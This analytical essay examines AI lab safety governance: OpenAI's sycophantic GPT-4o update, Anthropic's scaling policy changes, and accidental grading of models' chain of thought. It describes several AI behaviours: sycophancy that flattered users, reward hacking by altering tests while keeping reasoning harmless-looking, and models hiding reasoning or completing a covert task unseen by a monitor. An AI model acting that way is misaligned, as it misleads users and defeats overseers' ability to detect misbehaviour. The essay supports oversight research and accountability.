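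On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing further. The company used to allow months for the tests and now allowed only days, according to Semafor's summary of the report, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. Kokotajlo complained that no law required the company to tell the public what its models could do.

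The number of days spent on testing is only a rough measure of how thorough it was. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a developer with better tools can learn more in a week than it once could in a month. But a biologist who spends ten days trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model can't do the same work in two, and a laboratory study with volunteers has to run its full length. These slower tests are the most likely to suffer when a company cuts testing from months to days. The Financial Times report is hard to reconcile with Held's commitment of the previous summer, unless "more time" meant only a few days more than the week GPT-4o had received.

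### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, thirteen days after that report, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is much more revealing because it describes the review and the decision to launch.

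In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several weighted reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe or popular with users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, so the new signal probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

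The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff in long conversations | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
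| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of customers | These users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review did not include their work. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

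OpenAI then had to weigh the favourable figures against the testers' vague unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Its account doesn't identify who made the decision or describe a formal objection from the testers, so they were overruled only in the sense that OpenAI knew of their doubts and launched anyway.

Their doubts deserved more weight because OpenAI judged the user trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people show the model a business plan and 70 of the plans have a serious flaw. The old version points out the flaws and gets 40 thumbs-up, while the new one praises every plan and gets 60. The trial records a clear improvement, even though the 70 people with flawed plans are worse off and most of them don't know it yet. A larger trial would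 have the same problem.

The decision was still defensible, because a company that stopped every update someone found slightly off would release very little, and these testers hadn't pointed to a particular danger. But OpenAI could have asked them for examples and held the update for a few days while it investigated. It had announced no release date and expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would have been far less disruptive than for GPT-4o a year earlier.

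The Preparedness Framework offered little help here. OpenAI had published version 2 nine days before the rollout began. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that this version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The earlier version would probably not have caught the update either, since flattering one user at a time is very different from a disinformation campaign. OpenAI told CyberScoop soon afterwards that the framework is meant for releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks it has not already addressed. An update that is merely too agreeable does not fit that description, however many people use it.

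OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In Collingridge's terms, the release was a highly corrigible decision because OpenAI found the mistake within days and still had the old model to return to, though it could not take back advice that people had already followed.

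In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (a model presenting false statements as fact), deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress rather than to block releases. It also committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when user trials look good, which it had failed to do before. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the review, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

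### Where the checks failed, and what became of the repairs

GPT-4o's testers and their reviewers needed more time. More time would have made no difference in India, where the review never started. That trial needed a trigger that engineers at another company could not miss, and someone willing to switch the model off once the omission was discovered. Longer testing would probably have done little in April 2025 either, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The testers partly filled that gap, and the process failed when someone had to decide how much weight to give their judgement against the user figures.

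The three repairs were also unequal. Microsoft responded to the India disclosure by correcting the facts and pointing to the later approval, neither of which would prevent a repeat. Held's commitment to allow more time for testing was easy to check, and the Financial Times report suggests that OpenAI did not keep it for long.

The promises of 2025 were more specific, but the most important one, that a bad test result would stop a launch, is the hardest to observe. A sycophancy score in a later system card would show only that OpenAI ran the test. Outsiders kept asking about sycophancy after the rollback. In July, after a New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions.

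Launches that OpenAI held back provide better evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had decided to delay Astra while it strengthened security, and in September the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI can evidently postpone an important product when it fears a cyberattack or an agent that exceeds its authority. But those dangers are easier to explain to investors than a vague complaint about a chatbot's manner, and neither model had just done well with customers.

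## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pause pledge it dropped

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers. The promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework from an AI company. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 and now commits to a delay only in a few situations, which depend largely on its competitors.

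### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level came with a set of protections, and more dangerous models needed higher levels. The models of 2023 needed level 2. Level 3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It included a security standard, which protected the model's weights (the files of numbers needed to run it) against theft, and a deployment standard, which made it hard for users to get dangerous help.

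Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states the pledge as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Because the pledge covered training, it could have stopped a project long before launch. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development only at its "Critical" level.

The first version relied on tests fixed in advance. From October 2024, version 2.0 required Anthropic's staff to make the case that a model was still far enough below each threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model. If biologists could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a weapon, Anthropic had to apply level 3 protections and hold the model back until they were ready. Staff repeated the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted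 for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements.

### Who could stop a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model may go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists the officer's duties, and the company describes its current governance rules as similar to the earlier ones. The officer approves training and release decisions, resolves unclear points in the policy and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, which could catch a case like Microsoft's India test.

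Formally, this officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer and the chief executive share the final decision. But the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior employee could, but he also owns part of the company whose products he is reviewing.

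The board of directors supervises both the chief executive and the officer. Anthropic also added an unusual second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company announced it in September 2023, it planned for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic to elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. The Trust does not vote on ordinary launches. The chief executive and the officer inform the board and the Trust of their decisions promptly after making them, so the trustees' main power is to choose directors, who could replace the chief executive.

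Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. Reporting a suspected breach does not stop a launch while Anthropic investigates.

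### Missed requirements and the first level 3 release

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and disclosed four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

- The latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- The company had changed its tests of autonomous work without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one.
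- In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to give a warning while a model was still well short of the danger.

A three-day delay matters very little. Weak testing techniques are more serious because they can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. It also changed the rules behind most of them, extending the deadline to six months and replacing the fixed safety margin with a rougher estimate. It had a reasonable case for the longer interval, since the delay had produced better evaluations. But if a company changes a rule each time it breaks one, its record under the current rules will always be clean, however many breaches it has had.

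The policy's first demanding test came with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with the level 3 protections active for the first time. The policy was designed to require these protections unless Anthropic could rule out that a model crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed it, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It had published its plans for the safeguards seven months earlier: access controls, classifiers (smaller AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), slower monitoring in the background and a procedure for closing loopholes that users found.

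The company had loosened the policy twice in the preceding eight weeks. Version 2.1, of 31 March, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, narrowed the security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the control of a foreign government, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

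Anthropic argues in the change log that weapons misuse becomes a serious danger when many people can use an unguarded model. It says this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everybody than through theft of the model, which few employees could carry out anyway. The argument is plausible, but nothing in it was new in May 2025. Anthropic made the change shortly before it would have had to meet the standard, and the timing recalls the late objection from Alder's engineer.

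In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the level 3 classifiers had never covered the contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, about 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with models whose biological filters were off. A software setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had hired the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

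Anthropic later had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the harm was probably small. But Anthropic had made the right decision in May 2025 and then failed to enforce it for almost a year without noticing. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely.

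### What version 3.0 replaced the pledge with

Version 2.1 had defined another threshold, AI R&D-4, as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a full argument that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own, or that the company had contained the danger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

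Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, on 24 February. The current text has two lists of measures for each dangerous ability. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old promise to keep risks acceptable is now on that list.

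Anthropic added three practices alongside the lists. It sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why the benefits justify them. Outside experts review some of these reports.

The remaining part of the pause pledge is in an appendix and depends on the position of Anthropic's rivals. The first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

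| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
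| A competitor uses a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The fourth row follows from the other three and is the most likely situation in a close race. Even in the first row, a delay can end before the safety problem is solved, because a rival has caught up. The policy doesn't define a "significant" lead, and Anthropic decides whether it has one. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model that could help someone build a biological weapon unless the model also crosses the research threshold. For weapons risks, it plans to maintain or improve its level 3 protections.

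Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that Anthropic remains free to pause in any other circumstances, which it could do without a policy. In the current text, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

The new arrangement is stricter when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create the danger anyway. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the trustees can block the decision, which they cannot do for an ordinary launch. If Anthropic also considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals doesn't require its board's consent.

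### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company stops while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer study frontier models or influence the rest. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Kaplan told Time unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that the company wanted to stop "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

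The company had also hoped the original policy would change the behaviour of others, and it partly did. Its own staff built stronger safeguards, competitors wrote frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York drew on the idea. But governments moved slowly, and experts did not agree on how dangerous particular models were, which makes it hard to apply a rule that depends on a model crossing a danger threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change because he thought specific promises had been the wrong approach and ambitious goals would work better.

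GovAI gives the most careful defence of the change from outside the company. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It thinks that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Amodei (2026) has since tied the argument to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that would slow all frontier developers together and limit how far AI systems can improve themselves. A legal limit on all developers is the consistent remedy if competition makes a pause by one company useless. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

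The critics accept much of this logic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing openly and in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. A government negotiating a joint slowdown needs to believe that a developer will keep its word even when doing so goes against its interests. Many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not to let it interfere much with its business plans.

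Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, notes that investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and at $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. By May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion. The blog does not claim a causal link between the valuation and the policy change, and the dates alone cannot show one. Its better point is that Anthropic replaced a rule that could have prevented a release with reports that document one.

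The two sides disagree mainly about what a lone pause would achieve. Anthropic's case is strongest if a rival is weeks behind and careless. It is weaker if rivals would slow down too, or if a visible pause by a leading company would push a government to act. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had "not yet arisen" when it withdrew the promise, so nobody knows how rivals or governments would have responded.

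### Whether the pledge ever constrained anyone

For about two and a half years, the pledge did not force Anthropic to pause while others advanced, but it probably changed what the company worked on. Anthropic lists the policy's role as a "forcing function" among its successes, and the level 3 safeguards are the best evidence of this. If an unfinished classifier can delay a launch, the team building it will get engineers and computing power. Anthropic might have built the same safeguards for commercial or legal reasons, but it published the plans under its policy and used them when the policy required.

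That effect depended on employees believing the launch would wait. Once they expect the board to amend an awkward rule, the team with the unfinished classifier loses its best argument for resources, even if the rule is still in force. Such a change is easy to make. The chief executive and the officer propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so there is no notice period in which anyone could object.

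A pledge to pause can lead a lab to take more care over its safety measures for years and still fail in the one situation it was written for. If the lab withdraws the pledge as those measures become inadequate, people who relied on it have gained less than they thought. Anthropic may still pause without such a pledge. In 2026 it paused some training over safety concerns, although no rule in the appendix required it to.

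Anthropic now relies on the Roadmap for the pressure that the pledge once provided. It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it, and it has met several so far. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one that it completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated method of finding ways past Anthropic's weapons classifiers and have it match the combined results of the outsiders who try this for rewards. Goals like this can improve safeguards without ever delaying a product. Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it had started with "moderate confidence" of success.

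### Risk Reports and their outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have been willing to contradict Anthropic. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed both the original sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised version that Anthropic supplied on 3 March.

In February, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make. The reviewers had no power to stop the company, but they showed the public where its reasoning fell short.

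Anthropic published the second report, its *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. It disclosed the contractor failure and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a decision that senior staff had argued over. Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had left out the contractors. It now thought the risk had already been "low" at that time.

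Anthropic is unlikely to have written this only for favourable publicity, but it had also changed one of the thresholds it was measuring against. Until May, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but these models might have met the old threshold.

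In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not asked for a review when the August report came out. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, urged it to do so at least next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, but the contractor failure was in the section on weapons.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader could not judge the risk. At least 200 employees must receive the full report and can complain if they think the public version leaves out too much.

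### The research threshold and the stock market listing

Anthropic's threshold for automated research became the most important one in autumn 2026, while the company was preparing to go public. A model can meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that the speedup is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research and is likely to lead to further acceleration.

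Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In the illustration, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress and a factor of 2 would mean 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers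 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

A wider, 11-week METR investigation came out the same day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the acceleration was due to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind that judgement, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the most important point, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, though METR was free to disclose the redactions and how much its findings depended on them.

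Anthropic told investors in its prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet it. The next day it amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

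Acting on a forecast is sensible here because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old. But Anthropic gave no figures for the acceleration it expects and did not name the models it had in mind, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Meeting the threshold calls for more security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, closer study of Claude's behaviour and an outside review of the results. It does not automatically call for a pause. A delay is required only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and one of the first two situations in the table applies. Anthropic would struggle to claim clear evidence that no competitor was close, because OpenAI is aiming for its own automated researcher by March 2028.

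Just before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement against the company. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

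The listing gives Anthropic a legal reason to be accurate about its safety thresholds that it did not have when it wrote only for its own website, because American securities law penalises misleading statements to investors. Zinner found the 10 November determination in the prospectus but no separate announcement of it in the newsroom or on the policy page. The listing also puts pressure on Anthropic to avoid delays, because public shareholders will see the cost of any delay in the share price.

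Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the company's mission against profit but doesn't require them to put either first. The Trust was supposed to influence that judgment by choosing directors. But under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The founders and early investors may well keep enough votes to block such a change.

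The policy may soon change again. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering an amendment to keep people in control of that work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

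## The rule that training must not grade a model's reasoning

If Claude is to help design its successors under human control, people need to see what it is doing. One of the easiest ways is to read its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text and flags anything suspicious so that staff can block the action or investigate. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

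Anthropic and OpenAI try to protect the chain of thought with a training rule that whatever scores a model's attempt at a task should not have access to the reasoning behind it. Compliance depends on how engineers build the software that calculates rewards, not on an executive's approval at a launch meeting. In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had accidentally broken the rule.

### Why grading the reasoning backfires

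Suppose Alder trains a model to write software and awards 1 point for each program that passes a set of automatic tests. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, so they earn 0.4 points on average. The model can also cheat by altering the tests, which always earns 1 point. When it cheats, its reasoning usually mentions it. Alder's engineers notice this and add a grader that deducts a point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

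| What the model does | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats with harmless-looking reasoning | 1 | 1 |

Before the change, training rewarded cheating whether or not the reasoning revealed it. Afterwards, only cheating with harmless-looking reasoning earns full marks, so reinforcement learning makes it more frequent. The results may look good at first, because honest work now scores better than open cheating and some attempts will shift towards honest work. But Alder is likely to end up with a model that still cheats without the monitor detecting it. The engineers should have left the reasoning alone and repaired the tests so that altering them earned no points.

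*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the general case for protecting a model's written reasoning. Its roughly forty authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper pointed out that training pushes a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, while the reasoning normally affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. The reasoning can therefore reveal an intention that the model would be penalised for showing in its answer.

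They gave two reasons to expect such intentions to appear in the chain of thought. The first is the design of the Transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. Each time a Transformer produces a piece of text, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text, so the model has to work through a long series of dependent steps in its chain of thought, much as most people need paper for long division. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This habit is less dependable because training can change it more easily.

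Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will catch a dangerous plan. A model might write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

They also warned that a developer could lose monitorability without grading any reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning might push the reasoning text away from readable English, and new designs might let a model do long reasoning internally. Rewarding attractive answers can change the reasoning too, because the same network produces both. Even repairing the tests, as Alder should have done, exerts weak pressure if the engineers repair only the faults that the reasoning revealed, because the remaining faults are those that never appeared in any model's reasoning.

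The position paper is less absolute than the rule. It says that grading reasoning steps might make some models safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. It asks developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI later published many of its own tests for others to use and added results to the system cards of earlier models.

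### Anthropic's repeated error

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only episodes that involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

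Anthropic did not know how much this error had changed Mythos Preview, but thought it might have improved the model's ability to reason invisibly or keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a second task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the result cannot show whether the error contributed.

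Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed to an earlier, separate error that Anthropic had reported in the Opus 4.6 system card. That error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

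Redwood Research estimated that someone could have found the larger error in Opus 4.6 within a few hours, for example by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones all look clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would almost certainly miss the smaller error. It would also miss the larger one if the inspector had not been told that the reward code should not receive the model's reasoning.

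Redwood guessed that many teams had built training tasks in parallel and that no one was responsible for keeping reasoning out of all the graders. It estimated that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks to set up. These are an outsider's speculations, but they are plausible because the mistake happened more than once. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that a deadline or a commercial interest made Anthropic expose the reasoning. Such pressures may still have contributed indirectly, by leaving no one with time to set up the process.

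In Anthropic's defence, Redwood noted that the company's safety argument did not rely much on monitorability, and thought Anthropic took more care over the parts that mattered more. Anthropic was harsher, writing that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### OpenAI's accidental grading

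In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed a breach of its own. It had built a system to detect graders that could see the reasoning, and a scan of past training runs found some, including in the training of models it had already released. Redwood followed OpenAI closely and was still wrong, which suggests that outsiders can tell little about whether a developer keeps this rule.

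OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its account of accidentally grading models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the relevant attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Graders that saw the reasoning gave about the same scores as graders that did not, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on Instant's score.

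Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure had added. It still worried about rare statements. Suppose a model admits to a dangerous goal in one in every 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to move an average score, yet the model might learn to stop making the admission. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. It could not rule this out, partly because OpenAI treats the amount of its reinforcement learning as a commercial secret. Even a tiny share of a very large run may be more training than most published experiments have studied.

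In response to the review, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, and it now has an automated check for this fault. Redwood still doubted that outsiders should concentrate on the rule, because other influences may matter more. For example, OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, which could pass on unnoticed habits of concealment.

### Astra becomes harder to monitor

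OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline also affected monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions, the kind OpenAI uses in practice.

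Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before. This weakens the argument from necessity, since fewer dangerous tasks now require written reasoning. When Astra does write out its reasoning, it can control what it writes far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on this ability, up from 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

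OpenAI had earlier welcomed the opposite finding in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It had also reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to meaningfully harm monitorability. But Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning caused this. If so, the company lost part of what the rule was meant to protect even though it largely followed the rule.

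Astra's design added to the alarm because it reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let the model reason more before it writes anything (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in design do not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better.

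Some of the people in the dispute had co-written the 2025 position paper. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Another, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, also a co-author, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

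### One layer among several

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is that training a model well is the main protection against misalignment and has "no substitute". Monitoring lets the company see misbehaviour and adds another layer of protection. At launch, OpenAI extended its existing internal monitoring to cover customers' work with tools. It also found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

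This argument is reasonable, but whether it succeeds depends on how much the model's behavior improves and how much the monitor's catch rate falls. Suppose an older model takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor catches 90, so 10 go unnoticed. A better-behaved successor takes 50, but the monitor catches 70% of them, so 15 go unnoticed. The successor would do less undetected harm than the older model only if the monitor caught more than 80% of its harmful actions.

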